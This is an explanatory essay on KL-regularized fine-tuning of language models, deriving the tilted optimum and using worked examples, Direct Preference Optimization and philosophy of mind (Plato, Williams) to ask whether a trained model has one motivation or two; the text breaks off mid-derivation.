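# Whether KL-regularized fine-tuning gives a language model one motivation or two

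## The training objective, its optimum and the question

KL-regularized fine-tuning is a way to train a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and, by multiplying these probabilities, to every possible reply to a prompt. Designers start with a model that already writes fluently and adjust it to raise the score its replies receive, minus a penalty that grows as the adjusted model moves away from the original. The method is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), part of the training behind ChatGPT.

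The ideal result has an exact formula, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential of the score. The starting probabilities and the score can favour different replies. The question is whether a model that fits the formula has two conflicting motivations, one, or none.

### The base model, the reward and the penalty

The base model, π0, is the language model before reward training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was trained only to predict text. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, including RLHF, answered in two sentences and stopped. Reward training seldom starts from a model trained only to predict text.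 It usually starts from one already trained on example answers, according to Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

The reward is a number r(x) that training assigns to a reply x. A program can check an arithmetic answer and return 1 or 0, but for matters of taste people have to supply the judgments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four continuations of a text and asked for the best one. They fitted a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices and used its output as the reward. Such comparisons determine only differences in reward. As Zhao points out, adding the same constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own.

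Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward alone yields, at the optimum, a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply, or on the few that tie for first place. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal model would still keep repeating the same reply or replies. Earlier work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code had already found milder forms of this collapse, with less fluent and less varied text.

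The reward may also be unreliable. A reward model learns from a limited set of replies, and its scores for text unlike those replies are guesses. Hard optimization favors replies whose guessed scores are too high. Zhao mentions wordy answers that score well and confident answers that are false. Staying near the base model keeps the replies within the range where the reward model's scores are informative.

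Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, by holding the model close to the base model, π0. Their labelers judged style, so part of what the team wanted came from π0 and was not in the reward.

### Pricing the distance

The penalty needs a measure of how far a new model π has moved from π0. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

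KL(π || π0) = Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π0(x) )

The sum is over all possible replies. For each reply, take the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the base model. The logarithm of that ratio is then averaged over replies, weighted by their probabilities under the new model. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The result is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and positive otherwise.

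Suppose the base model splits its probability evenly between two replies and the new model splits it 90 to 10. The divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51 nats, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, which would be the same in both directions.

The training objective subtracts this quantity, times a coefficient β, from the average reward:

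J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π || π0)

E[r(x)] is the average reward over replies sampled from π. The coefficient β is a positive number that sets how much the average reward must rise to offset each nat of departure from the base model. At β = 0.1, a departure of 5 nats increases the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.5.

### Deriving the optimum

To find the π that maximizes J, we fix one prompt and omit it from the notation. Replies have a maximum length and the vocabulary is finite, so the set of possible replies is finite, as *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) notes. A model is then a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and we can find the maximum with ordinary calculus. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) gives the calculation for reinforcement learning in general, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu,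 Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) sets out the steps for language models.

The only complication is that the probabilities must sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ, builds that condition into the function to be maximized:

L = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π0(x) ) + λ ( Σ π(x) − 1 )

At the maximum, a tiny change in any single π(x) must leave L level. Differentiating with respect to π(x) and setting the result to zero gives

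r(x) − β [ log( π(x) / π0(x) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

where the 1 comes from the product rule, because π(x) stands both outside and inside the logarithm. Rearranged, this is

log( π(x) / π0(x) ) = r(x)/β + (λ/β − 1)

The bracket on the right is the same for every reply. Taking exponentials of both sides turns it into a constant multiplier, and the condition that probabilities sum to one settles its value. What remains is the tilted optimum:

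π*(x) = π0(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(x) exp( r(x)/β )

Here π0(x) is the base factor and exp(r(x)/β) is the reward factor. The normalizing constant Z is the sum of their products over all replies, and it only rescales those products so that they sum to 1.

The calculus finds a level point, which might in principle be one of several. *EXACT* (2026) closes the gap: the objective is strictly concave, a surface with a single summit, so the maximizer is unique. *Beyond the Last Loop* rewrites the objective in a way that makes this visible, using a teacher model where the base model stands here:

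J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

The first term does not depend on π, so any model other than π* falls short of the best achievable value by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

### From a product to a sum

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log π*(x) = log π0(x) + r(x)/β − log Z

The first term on the right comes from the base model and the second from the reward. The third is the same for every reply, so it drops out whenever one compares two replies, a and b:

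log( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = log( π0(a) / π0(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

A conflict, if there is one, is easiest to see in this form. Suppose the base model makes reply a one hundred times as likely as reply b, b earns 0.5 more reward, and β is 0.1. The base term is +4.6 and the reward term is −5, so they nearly cancel, and b ends up about one and a half times as likely as a. If two replies earn equal reward, the reward term is zero and they keep the ratio they had in the base model. Nicolicioiu and colleagues use this property to contrast this kind of training with a rival method.

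The reward and β affect the optimum only through the quotient r(x)/β, so doubling both leaves π* unchanged. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat the coefficient as absorbable into the reward. This matters for the question of whose trade-off β expresses, because β cannot be separated from the reward in the final distribution.

If the base model gives a reply zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the reply's reward. Neural language models rarely give an exact zero, though Zhao adds that the probability of a whole reply can be astronomically small.

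### Very large and very small β

As β grows, r(x)/β shrinks towards zero for every reply, so the reward factor approaches 1 and the optimum approaches the base model. As β shrinks, differences in reward outweigh differences in base-model probability, and the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring replies among those the base model can produce.

A reward of 1 for correct replies and 0 for wrong ones makes this easy to compute. If the base model is correct with probability p, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct reply, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β). For a base model that is right one time in a hundred:

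| β | Probability of a correct reply at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

The gain in reward and the KL penalty nearly balance around β = 0.2. To eliminate every wrong reply, the model has to move log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the reference model. At β = 0.2, this adds a penalty of 0.92 and raises expected reward by 0.99.

When many replies tie for the highest reward, a model could divide its probability among them in any way and still earn the maximum. *Beyond the Last Loop* shows that as the KL coefficient approaches zero, π* approaches the division closest to the reference model, where the tied replies keep their relative proportions and the probability of every other reply goes to zero. So the base factor still shapes the output when the coefficient is close to zero, wherever the reward leaves a choice open.

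The formula for π* describes where training would end if it succeeded completely. Nobody can list every reply to compute Z, so designers approximate. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes that many of their algorithms optimize stand-ins for the exact objective. A network may be unable to represent π*, and designers usually stop training before it converges. Some leave out the explicit penalty. Conclusions drawn from the formula apply to a real model only to the extent that the model approximates π*.

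### Two questions and four answers

A motivation here is a state that moves a system towards an outcome. Beliefs, skills and habits also shape what a system does, but they are not motivations. Whether language models have motivations is disputed.

The question is whether two factors can conflict once training has combined them into a single distribution. At the optimum, that distribution is a product, so both factors affect the probability of every reply. In a mixture, by contrast, some replies would come from π0 and others from a reward-seeking component, and one could sort them by origin. Being able to write log π* as a sum of two terms is little evidence of two competing motivations, because any distribution can be written as a product of two others in infinitely many ways. To find two motivations in π*, one needs a reason to think that this particular split corresponds to something in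 the model.

The other question is whether the trade-off is the model's own. People choose β, often by trial and error. In *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), high values stalled training, very low values made the model collapse, and the researchers settled on 0.001 because it worked best on their task. It seems odd to call a number found that way the model's own view of how much reward a nat of divergence is worth. But the fact that people chose β doesn't settle the question by itself. A person's way of weighing caution against gain is still their own, even though upbringing and temperament determine much of it.

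Four answers to the first question remain possible. One is that π* has no motivations that could conflict. It is a list of probabilities, and combining two sources of information doesn't require a motivation, just as a weather forecast combines the usual climate with today's readings. Korbak and colleagues prefer to interpret the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, which is consistent with this answer.

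Another answer is that there is exactly one. The penalty can be folded into the reward to make a single score,

r'(x) = r(x) + β ( log π0(x) − log π(x) )

and Ziegler and colleagues did train their models on a score of this form. If training instils a motivation at all, on this view, it instils one, aimed at r'. The difficulty is that r' contains π, so a reply's score falls as the model produces it more often. Put π* into the formula and r' comes out as β log Z for every reply. A model at the optimum would then have a single motivation by which no reply is better than any other, and that is a strange thing to call a motivation.

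A third answer is that the reward factor is a motivation and the base factor is a habit or skill. The base model supplies grammar, relevance and a sense of how texts usually go, and the reward determines what those abilities are used for. This fits how Ziegler's team used the penalty, which was to keep the text coherent. A habit can interfere with an aim without being a second motivation, as when someone who has moved house drives to their old address by mistake.

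The last answer, that there are two motivations, requires the most proof. Its defender must show that the base factor moves the model towards outcomes of its own, rather than merely making some replies easier to produce than others.

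## A thirsty man who will not drink: tests for two motivations

Anyone who says that the tilted optimum contains two motivations needs a way to count them. Plato offered the beginnings of one in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC. He argued that the human soul has parts, on the evidence that people sometimes refuse what they want.

### Plato's argument

In Book IV of Plato's Republic, Socrates asks whether we learn, get angry and want food with three different things in us or with the whole soul each time. He starts from the principle that the same thing can't do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. Where that seems to happen, more than one thing must be involved.

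The qualifications matter when something seems to be at rest and in motion at once. If a man stands still and waves his hands, one part of him is at rest and another part is moving. A spinning top is a harder case because the whole top spins. Socrates answers that as long as the top doesn't tilt, it is at rest with respect to its axis and in motion with respect to its circumference.

Socrates then adds that wanting something and rejecting it are opposites, like pulling a thing toward you and pushing it away. His next premise is that thirst in itself is a desire for drink, not specifically for hot, cold or good drink. Plato needs this premise because his argument requires thirst to persist whatever the reasons against drinking. Socrates expects someone to object that everyone wants good things, so thirst must be for good drink. If that were right, a man who learned that the water was bad would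 no longer thirst for it, and refusing it would involve no conflict.

The last premise is the observation that some people are thirsty and refuse to drink. Glaucon, who is answering the questions, says that this is common. Such a man is drawn to a drink and holds back from the same drink at the same time, and by the principle a single thing can't do both. So something in him urges him to drink, and something different forbids it and wins. Plato calls the first part "appetitive" and the second "rational", since the refusal comes from reasoning.

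Socrates compares the man to an archer. One of the archer's hands pushes the bow away while the other draws it near, although people say loosely that his hands do both at once. The comparison makes the conclusion look easier than it is, because nobody can see thirst and prudence side by side the way they can see an archer's two hands.

Plato also argues for a third part, the seat of anger, and two of his examples are useful here. In the first, Leontius was walking up to Athens from its port when he noticed corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look but was also repelled. For a while he resisted and covered his head. Then he gave in and ran up to the bodies, but he still protested, cursing his own eyes for wanting the sight. In the second, Glaucon says that children are full of anger from birth but acquire reason late, if ever, so anger and reason must be different things.

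### Having two desires and satisfying both

Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out a gap in the argument in 1966. Barry and Nally, in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, quote his objection that the incompatibility "belongs to the possibility of satisfying both desires, not of having both desires." A man can want to drink and also want not to drink without contradiction, whereas a thing can't both move and not move in the same respect at the same time.

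Barry and Nally explain the objection by separating an attitude, such as wanting or believing, from its content, which is what the person wants or believes. Features of the content don't automatically carry over to the attitude. For example, a thought about the nineteenth-century American Civil War can take place in the twenty-first century. Plato knew this, since he says that knowledge of disease isn't diseased. "Mental conflict" can therefore mean that two attitudes can't coexist or that their contents can't both come true. Plato's principle applies only to conflict in the first sense, but the thirsty man seems to have conflict only in the second. Either "opposites" changes its meaning partway through, which makes the argument invalid, or it doesn't, and Plato hasn't shown that the man undergoes opposites.

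Barry and Nally try to repair Plato's argument. They argue that a desire involves a disposition, so someone who wants to drink will drink when the opportunity comes, other things being equal, and someone who wants not to drink will refrain. If a soul without parts had both desires and was offered water, it would both drink and not drink. That is a contradiction, so no such soul can have both desires. R. F. Stalley had already noted that a stronger desire can block a weaker one, in which case other things aren't equal. Barry and Nally reply that we can form a complete idea of a merely thirsty soul without mentioning reasoning. They therefore treat a desire not to drink as external to that soul, much as a person who tackled the man would be, and the argument can set outside interference aside.

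They admit that the repair has a drawback, which is that it assumes capacities we can conceive of separately really are separate. They don't defend that assumption. Someone could make the same assumption about a language model, since we can describe the base model without mentioning the reward, and the designers may even have it saved as its own file. But this doesn't show that the trained model has two parts, because training could have combined what used to be separate.

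Barry and Nally also give an example that fits the tilted optimum rather well. Two equal forces act on a body without parts, one pushing and one pulling, and the body stays where it is. This involves no contradiction and gives no reason to conclude that the body has parts. In logarithmic form, the base model and the reward likewise contribute terms that may have opposite signs but add up to one number, which is no better a reason to divide the model than the opposing forces are to divide the body.

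But MacIntyre's objection also helps the case for two motivations. If an undivided soul can have two desires that it can't satisfy together, then two motivations don't require two parts, and a single network with one set of weights could have both.

### What happens to the side that loses

Conflicts between beliefs end differently from conflicts between desires. Bernard Williams compares the two in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", included in *Problems of the Self*. Suppose a man believes that someone became a minister in October 1964 and that the same person is a Conservative. The two beliefs are consistent until he learns that no minister who took office then was a Conservative. That discovery weakens at least one of them, because to believe something is to believe that it is true. Once he decides which belief is false, he no longer holds it. Williams allows that people sometimes say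 they can't help believing what they know to be untrue, but he regards such cases as secondary and peculiar.

Williams also describes a thirsty man, but his is lazy too. The man is comfortable in his chair, and the drinks are somewhere else. Finding out that he can't both stay seated and have a drink weakens neither desire. In general, Williams says, a desire that isn't acted on may come back as a desire for something of the same sort, or for another particular thing of that sort. If the chance has gone for good, it may come back as regret. Putting the drinks within arm's reach would have ended this man's conflict, so the conflict came from the layout of the room. Plato seems to have allowed for such conflicts too, because, as Williams reads him, two appetites can conflict without belonging to different parts of the soul.

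People do regret losing beliefs, as when a father finally has to accept that his son didn't survive a shipwreck. Williams answers that the father's belief doesn't explain the regret unless we add that he wanted it to be true. When someone regrets that a desire went unsatisfied, the desire alone explains the regret.

This suggests what to look for in the tilted optimum. If its two factors are like a prior belief and new evidence, a conflict between them should end as the one about the minister did. If they are like thirst and laziness, the losing one may partly remain.

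Williams went on to argue that moral obligations resemble desires in this respect, and his critics mostly responded to that claim. Philippa Foot objected to his using leftover obligations to argue against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. She grants that, in one sense of the word, a person can have two obligations that can't be reconciled. But a person can also have two social engagements that clash, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about engagements. Both engagements are still in the person's diary after they choose one, so anyone counting motivations should remember that what survives a conflict needn't be a desire.

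Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, objects that Williams never explains when a defeated reason still binds, which he would need to do to get from a reason's defeat to regret. Someone who lies to a killer at the door, when only the lie can help prevent a murder, has nothing to regret because the reason against lying has lapsed. Someone who misses an appointment with a friend to help an accident victim also does the right thing, but his reason to keep the appointment still binds because the friend never released him from the promise.

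Fives then tries to fill the gap. Williams's opponents hold that defeat always cancels a reason. They argue that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, and that two obligations add up to one obligation to do both things. Williams had rejected the second claim, and without it Fives sees no ground for a general rule that defeat cancels reasons. Some defeated reasons lapse and others don't. If the same is true of desires, a conflict that leaves no regret may still have been a conflict. In any case, Williams claimed only that a losing desire *may* return.

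### Four tests

None of these philosophers drew up a checklist, but their arguments suggest four things to look for.

| Test | Question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition | Do the two states favor different acts? | Necessary for a conflict |
| Separate change | Can one vary while the other stays the same? | Necessary for there being two |
| Remainder | Does the loser leave a trace? | Only a sign |
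| Own weighing | Does the system itself settle the trade-off? | Only a sign of two motivations, but necessary for the trade-off to be the system's own |

The opposition test uses Plato's premise that wanting and rejecting are opposites, with MacIntyre's correction that the two attitudes can coexist as long as their contents clash. Two motivations that always agreed would fail this test, though they would still be two. The test is also easy to pass, since even a body between two opposing forces passes it.

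The test of separate change comes from Plato's remark about children. If nothing could change one state without changing the other, they would be two in name only. A language model passes the test only if something in the finished model varies while something else in it stays the same. The test is easy to misapply, because designers can change the reward while keeping the same base model. They do this before training, so it shows only that training has two inputs.

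Leontius cursing his eyes is an early example of a remainder, and Williams supplies the theory. Fives's objection makes the absence of a remainder weak evidence against a second motivation, and Foot's engagements show that its presence can mislead. It is also unclear how much of a trace is enough. The formula guarantees that equally rewarded replies keep their probability ratio from the base model, which is a trace of the base factor. But this trace is much weaker than the remainders Williams describes, which have effects of their own. A man looks for something similar to what he gave up, or tries to make it up to the person he let down.

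Plato's thirsty man already does his own weighing, since the thing that forbids him to drink is in his soul. Barry and Nally call it absurd to suggest that somebody tackles him each time he reaches for the cup. But an agent can have two motivations without doing its own weighing. A child who wants both cake and ice cream has two desires even if a parent chooses between them. Own weighing matters more for the other question, whether a trade-off at a rate the designers fixed can be the model's own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive a person's own.

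The tests can count the motivations of something that has them, but they can't establish that it has any. A room with a heater and an air conditioner would pass, though nobody thinks the room has conflicting motivations. The two machines push the temperature in opposite directions, and anyone can turn one down without adjusting the other. The room settles at a temperature in between, which shows the effect of both.

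### What makes a state a motivation

Beliefs and desires call for different responses when the world doesn't match them. A man who believes there is orange juice in the fridge should drop the belief if he finds none. If he wants orange juice, finding none doesn't make the desire wrong, and he may go to the shop. In Barry and Nally's terms, the content of a belief is what would make it true, and the content of a desire is what would satisfy it, which a person with the desire is disposed to bring about.

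A motivation takes more than a disposition. Barry and Nally give the example of a fragile vase, which is disposed to break when dropped but doesn't want to break. Its fragility leads to breaking in only one way, which is that something hits it. The thirsty man can go to the fridge, try the tap or ask a neighbor, and if one route fails he tries another. Some flexibility of this kind, in which the means vary with the circumstances while the end stays the same, separates a motivation from a mere tendency, though nobody has a precise figure for how much it takes.

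In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask a similar question about language models, namely whether they have internal states that represent the world and robust dispositions to act. They are confident about the representations. Whether a model has the dispositions depends on whether its outputs are stable enough for the pursuit of goals to be the best explanation of them. Goldstein and Levinstein thought the models' behavior in games suggested the sort of planning that goes with beliefs and desires, but they judged the evidence inconclusive.

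Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behavior. Representationalists hold that a desire is a state inside the system that represents an outcome and plays the right role in producing behavior, so on their view two systems could behave identically and want different things.

Interpretationism may leave the number of motivations undetermined. In the earlier example, the base term favored reply a by 4.6 and the reward term favored reply b by 5. Two desires of those strengths could explain the result, but so could a single overall preference of 0.4 for b, or a desire of strength 1 for a and one of strength 1.4 for b. All three explanations give the same odds, and we can construct similar ones for every reply to every prompt. Somebody who sees only the replies, even an unlimited number of them, can't tell which explanation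 is right.

An interpretationist can answer that the best explanation is the simplest one across many prompts. If the base model's leanings are all about style and the reward is all about correctness, that may favor two motivations, because two short descriptions may be simpler than one long one. Simplicity can also favor one motivation, or favor neither explanation. An economist describes a shopper who trades price against quality as maximizing a single utility function, while her friends say she wants to save money and get good shoes. Both accounts predict the same purchases. If neither is better, an interpretationist has to accept that there is no fact about whether she has one motivation or two.

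A representationalist can also look for evidence in a model's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers trained probes, separate programs that read this activity, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. That alone doesn't show that the model uses a representation of the board, because a probe might extract the list of moves from the activity and compute the board from it. To rule this out, researchers can edit the activity and check whether the model's moves change to match the edit.

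The same method could in principle apply to motivations. Researchers would look for one internal state that tracks how much reward a reply would earn and another that tracks how probable the reply is under the base model. They would edit one, leave the other alone and see whether the model's choice shifts as expected. A positive result would show that the two can change separately within a single trained model at run time, which is much better evidence of two motivations than two terms in a formula. The formula doesn't guarantee that these states exist. Reward training adjusts the same weights that produced the base model's probabilities, and a network might compute the product without computing either factor.

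Finding a state in the fine-tuned model that tracks the base model's probabilities would not by itself show a second motivation. The state might only be information the model uses, like Othello-GPT's representation of the board. To count as a desire, it would also have to move the model toward something.

### Is the tendency to produce likely text a desire?

If a base model gives one reply a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, it will produce the less likely reply about three times in ten. Something that wanted its text to be as likely as possible would always produce the more likely reply. A desire to match the frequencies in its training text could explain the model's behavior, but it would be an odd desire, because no single reply could satisfy or frustrate it. This doesn't prove that the model has no desire to produce likely text, since people don't always choose what they want most either.

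A model that desired likely text should also pursue it flexibly. For example, it could steer a difficult conversation toward the alphabet or a nursery rhyme, where the next word is easy to guess. Ordinary prediction training doesn't reward this kind of steering. In the procedure Goldstein and Levinstein describe, the model receives the beginning of an existing text, such as the first line of *Anna Karenina*, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the next word. The model's guess doesn't change what Tolstoy wrote, so it can't improve its score by making the text easier to predict.

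That is some evidence against the desire, but how a system was trained doesn't settle what it ended up with. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the argument that, because language models were trained only to predict words, they can't represent the world. The same caution applies to arguing that this training means they can't want anything.

Part of what the base model contributes can be called skill. That part explains why the trained model can write a grammatical sentence at all, and why some replies are practically out of reach. But a skill doesn't incline anyone to use it. A woman who speaks French doesn't therefore speak it to everyone. The base factor is more than a skill because it does incline the model toward some replies. In the example with replies a and b, it almost canceled a reward difference of 0.5.

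Habit is therefore the better description, at least as a default. A prompt triggers the tendency, which then runs regardless of results. A habit can oppose an aim, vary separately from it and leave a trace after being overridden, so the base factor could pass the first three tests and still not be a motivation.

The base factor may carry a motivation after all, because the people who wrote the training text wanted things. A base model that continues a sales letter produces persuasion, and the usual starting point for reward training has also learned from example answers whose writers were trying to help. The model may have picked up some of the writers' flexibility along with their words, so that when one way of helping fails, it tries another. Its motivation would then be to help somebody or to make a sale, and likely text would be a by-product. The probabilities π0(x) for a single prompt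 can't settle this, because a habit and a desire can give a reply the same probability. A test would have to block the model's usual way of reaching the goal and check whether it finds another.

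## A model with three possible replies: recovering the two factors

With only three possible replies, we can write out the whole tilted optimum and try to recover the base model and the reward from it. Suppose a user asks a language model for its opinion of a poem. The model can praise the poem, hint at a weak line, or give a full critique. The base model gives these replies probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The reward is 0 for praise, 1 for the hint and 3 for the critique, so the base model's most likely reply has the lowest reward.

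At β = 1 the reward factor multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.09. The products are 0.700, 0.680 and 1.004, and dividing each by their sum, Z = 2.384, gives the optimum. The table also shows a higher and a lower coefficient.

| | Praise | Hint | Critique | Average reward | Distance from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0 |
| β = 3 | 0.591 | 0.295 | 0.115 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
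| β = 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.888 | 2.74 | 2.37 |

At β = 1 the objective is 1.55 − 0.68 = 0.87. The unchanged base model would score 0.40. A model that always gave the critique would get a reward of 3, but subtracting its distance from the base, log 20 or about 3.00 nats, would leave a score close to zero.

As β falls, the hint becomes more likely at β = 3 and then less likely again. It gains at first because most of the remaining probability is on praise, which has a lower reward. As β falls further, the critique's probability grows faster, which reduces the hint's probability as well as that of praise. The hint looks like a compromise, but the formula gives it no advantage for that.

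### Other factors with the same product

The uniqueness proof in *EXACT* shows only that a given base, reward and coefficient have exactly one optimum. But someone who knows only the finished probabilities, 0.294, 0.285 and 0.421, can pick any base that gives every reply some probability and find a reward that makes those probabilities optimal. To calculate each reply's reward, they divide its finished probability by its probability under the chosen base, take the logarithm and multiply by β.

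Here are four choices at β = 1. Only differences in reward matter, so praise is set to zero in each row.

| Base (praise, hint, critique) | Reward that gives the same optimum | Distance moved (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.68 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, −0.03, 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 0.042, 0.114, 0.844 | 0, −1.03, −2.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.294, 0.285, 0.421 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the row with the even base, the reward is r + log π0. The log π0 term adds the original base model's leanings to the reward, and they nearly cancel the original reward r. On this account, the model started with no preference among the replies and learned a mild preference for critiques.

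The next row swaps the roles. Its base is exp(r), rescaled to add up to one, and its reward is log π0. The model now starts out giving critiques 84% of the time, and training rewards praise. The base and the reward still conflict, but the preference for praise, which used to come from the base, now comes from the reward. In the last row, the base is the finished distribution and the reward is the same for every reply, so there is no conflict.

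Nor do the numbers reveal β, since doubling it along with the rewards changes nothing.

In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems with the base model's log-probability, log π0, as the reward and no penalty for distance from the base model. The ideal result is a model that always gives the base model's most likely reply, which in the poem example is praise. Something that wanted likely text would behave the same way. Training was unstable. One model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 63.5% of a standard set of problems when the team stopped training early, but only 19.6% at the end of training. The team traced the instability to reply length, because short replies tend to have higher total probability. When they held the length fixed and left the end-of-text marker out of the score, the model solved 60.0% at the end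 of training.

The term log π0 can serve as a target as well as a starting point, and the two uses lead to different behavior when the objective contains nothing else. In the tilted optimum, both uses give the same product, so the final probabilities don't show which one the designers intended.

### Comparing two finished models

We could recover both factors if we also had a second model, the optimum for β = 0.5, and knew that the base and the reward were the same in both cases. The log odds of a critique against praise are 0.361 at β = 1 and 3.361 at β = 0.5. Halving β doubles the reward term and leaves the base term unchanged, so the reward term at β = 1 is 3.361 − 0.361 = 3. The base term is then 0.361 − 3 = −2.639, which is log(0.05/0.70).

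Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a related result for agents that make a series of decisions and receive a bonus for randomness. In a single environment, many rewards fit the same behavior. One can recover the reward, up to a constant, by observing behavior in sufficiently different environments or under two discount factors, which set how much later rewards count.

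This doesn't pass the test of separate change, because the comparison involves two models, and someone with only the β = 1 model can't lower its β.

Users can often change a finished model's sampling temperature, a setting that makes its choices more or less random. With three single-step replies, halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results, which gives 0.250, 0.236 and 0.514. The log odds of a critique against praise double from 0.361 to 0.722, because the reward term goes from 3 to 6 and the base term from −2.64 to −5.28. The temperature changes both terms in the same proportion, so it can't separate them.

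### Reading a reward off a model

Direct Preference Optimization, a widely used training method, runs the formula backwards to train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

They start from a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers reply a to reply b depends only on the difference in reward:

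P(a preferred to b) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( r(a) − r(b) ) ) )

With the rewards in the poem example, a labeler would prefer the critique to praise 95% of the time and the hint to praise 73% of the time. Next, they rearrange the tilted optimum to put the reward on the left:

r(x) = β log( π*(x) / π0(x) ) + β log Z

The term with Z cancels in the difference between two rewards, so the preference formula contains only the probabilities of the two language models. Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the model they are training, π, and adjust it to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The implicit reward of π is β log(π(x)/π0(x)).

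In the poem example, training starts with π equal to π0, so every implicit reward is zero. Most labelers choose the critique over praise, and each such choice raises the critique's probability relative to that of praise. The worse the implicit rewards predicted a choice, the larger the adjustment. Once the critique's implicit reward is 3 higher than that of praise, the many small adjustments toward the critique cancel the few large ones toward praise. If the labelers follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and training succeeds completely, the model's final probabilities are 0.294, 0.285 and 0.421. Its implicit rewards are −0.87, 0.13 and 2.13, which are the original 0, 1 and 3 with log Z subtracted from each.

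Direct preference optimization also worked in an experiment. Rafailov's team trained a version of GPT-2 to continue film reviews favorably and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so that they could measure both the reward and the distance from the base model. Direct preference optimization earned more reward at each distance than the usual reinforcement learning algorithm did.

Rafailov and colleagues define the implicit reward using both the trained model and the base model, and their main theorem takes the base model as given. Their paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", suggests instead that the reward is in the language model itself. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the training signal as a difference between two margins. In the poem example, the trained model's margin for a critique over praise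 is 0.36 and the base model's is −2.64, so computing the difference, 3, requires both models.

If the base model is missing, recovering the reward requires a substitute. *Reward Auditor* (2025) assumes in that case that π0(x) = 1 for every reply, so the recovered reward depends only on the trained model's probabilities. This has the same effect as the even base in the table. It would rank the hint slightly below praise, although the training reward ranked it above. Rafailov and colleagues, working with a set of dialogues from an unknown model, trained a substitute base on the replies that people had preferred.

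Designers usually know which model they started from, so they can tell which factors went into training, namely those in the first row of the table. But this is a fact about the model's history, and two networks with different histories could have identical weights. If motivations are states of a network, those two networks have the same motivations. Someone who thinks a state's history partly determines which state it is could reject this step, but they would need to defend that view.

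### Does simplicity pick out the right factors?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a reason to doubt that an interpretationist can do without the history by choosing the simplest account of the behavior. They ask whether knowing exactly what an agent does in every situation would reveal what it wants. They split the agent into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behavior. In the poem example, the base model and the coefficient would belong to the planner.

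For any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior when given that reward, even if only by ignoring the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such planners, because degenerate pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Describing a planner that ignores its reward takes little more than describing the behavior, which every other pair must also encode. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost no length. Rewards of 0, −1 and −3, with a planner that seeks low reward, explain the three replies as well as the original pair does and take about as long to write down.

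The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, and the intended pair would be the shortest in an artificial enough language. It also concerns agents that always do the same thing in the same situation, whereas the tilted optimum is random. Still, the argument counts against relying on simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one needs further assumptions about what agents want or how they plan, which observation can't provide. People seem to share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

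### One score and a bonus for randomness

The best case for a single motivation starts from the KL divergence itself. Write H(π) for the entropy of a distribution, −Σ π(x) log π(x), which measures how random it is. Then

−KL(π || π0) = H(π) + E[log π0(x)]

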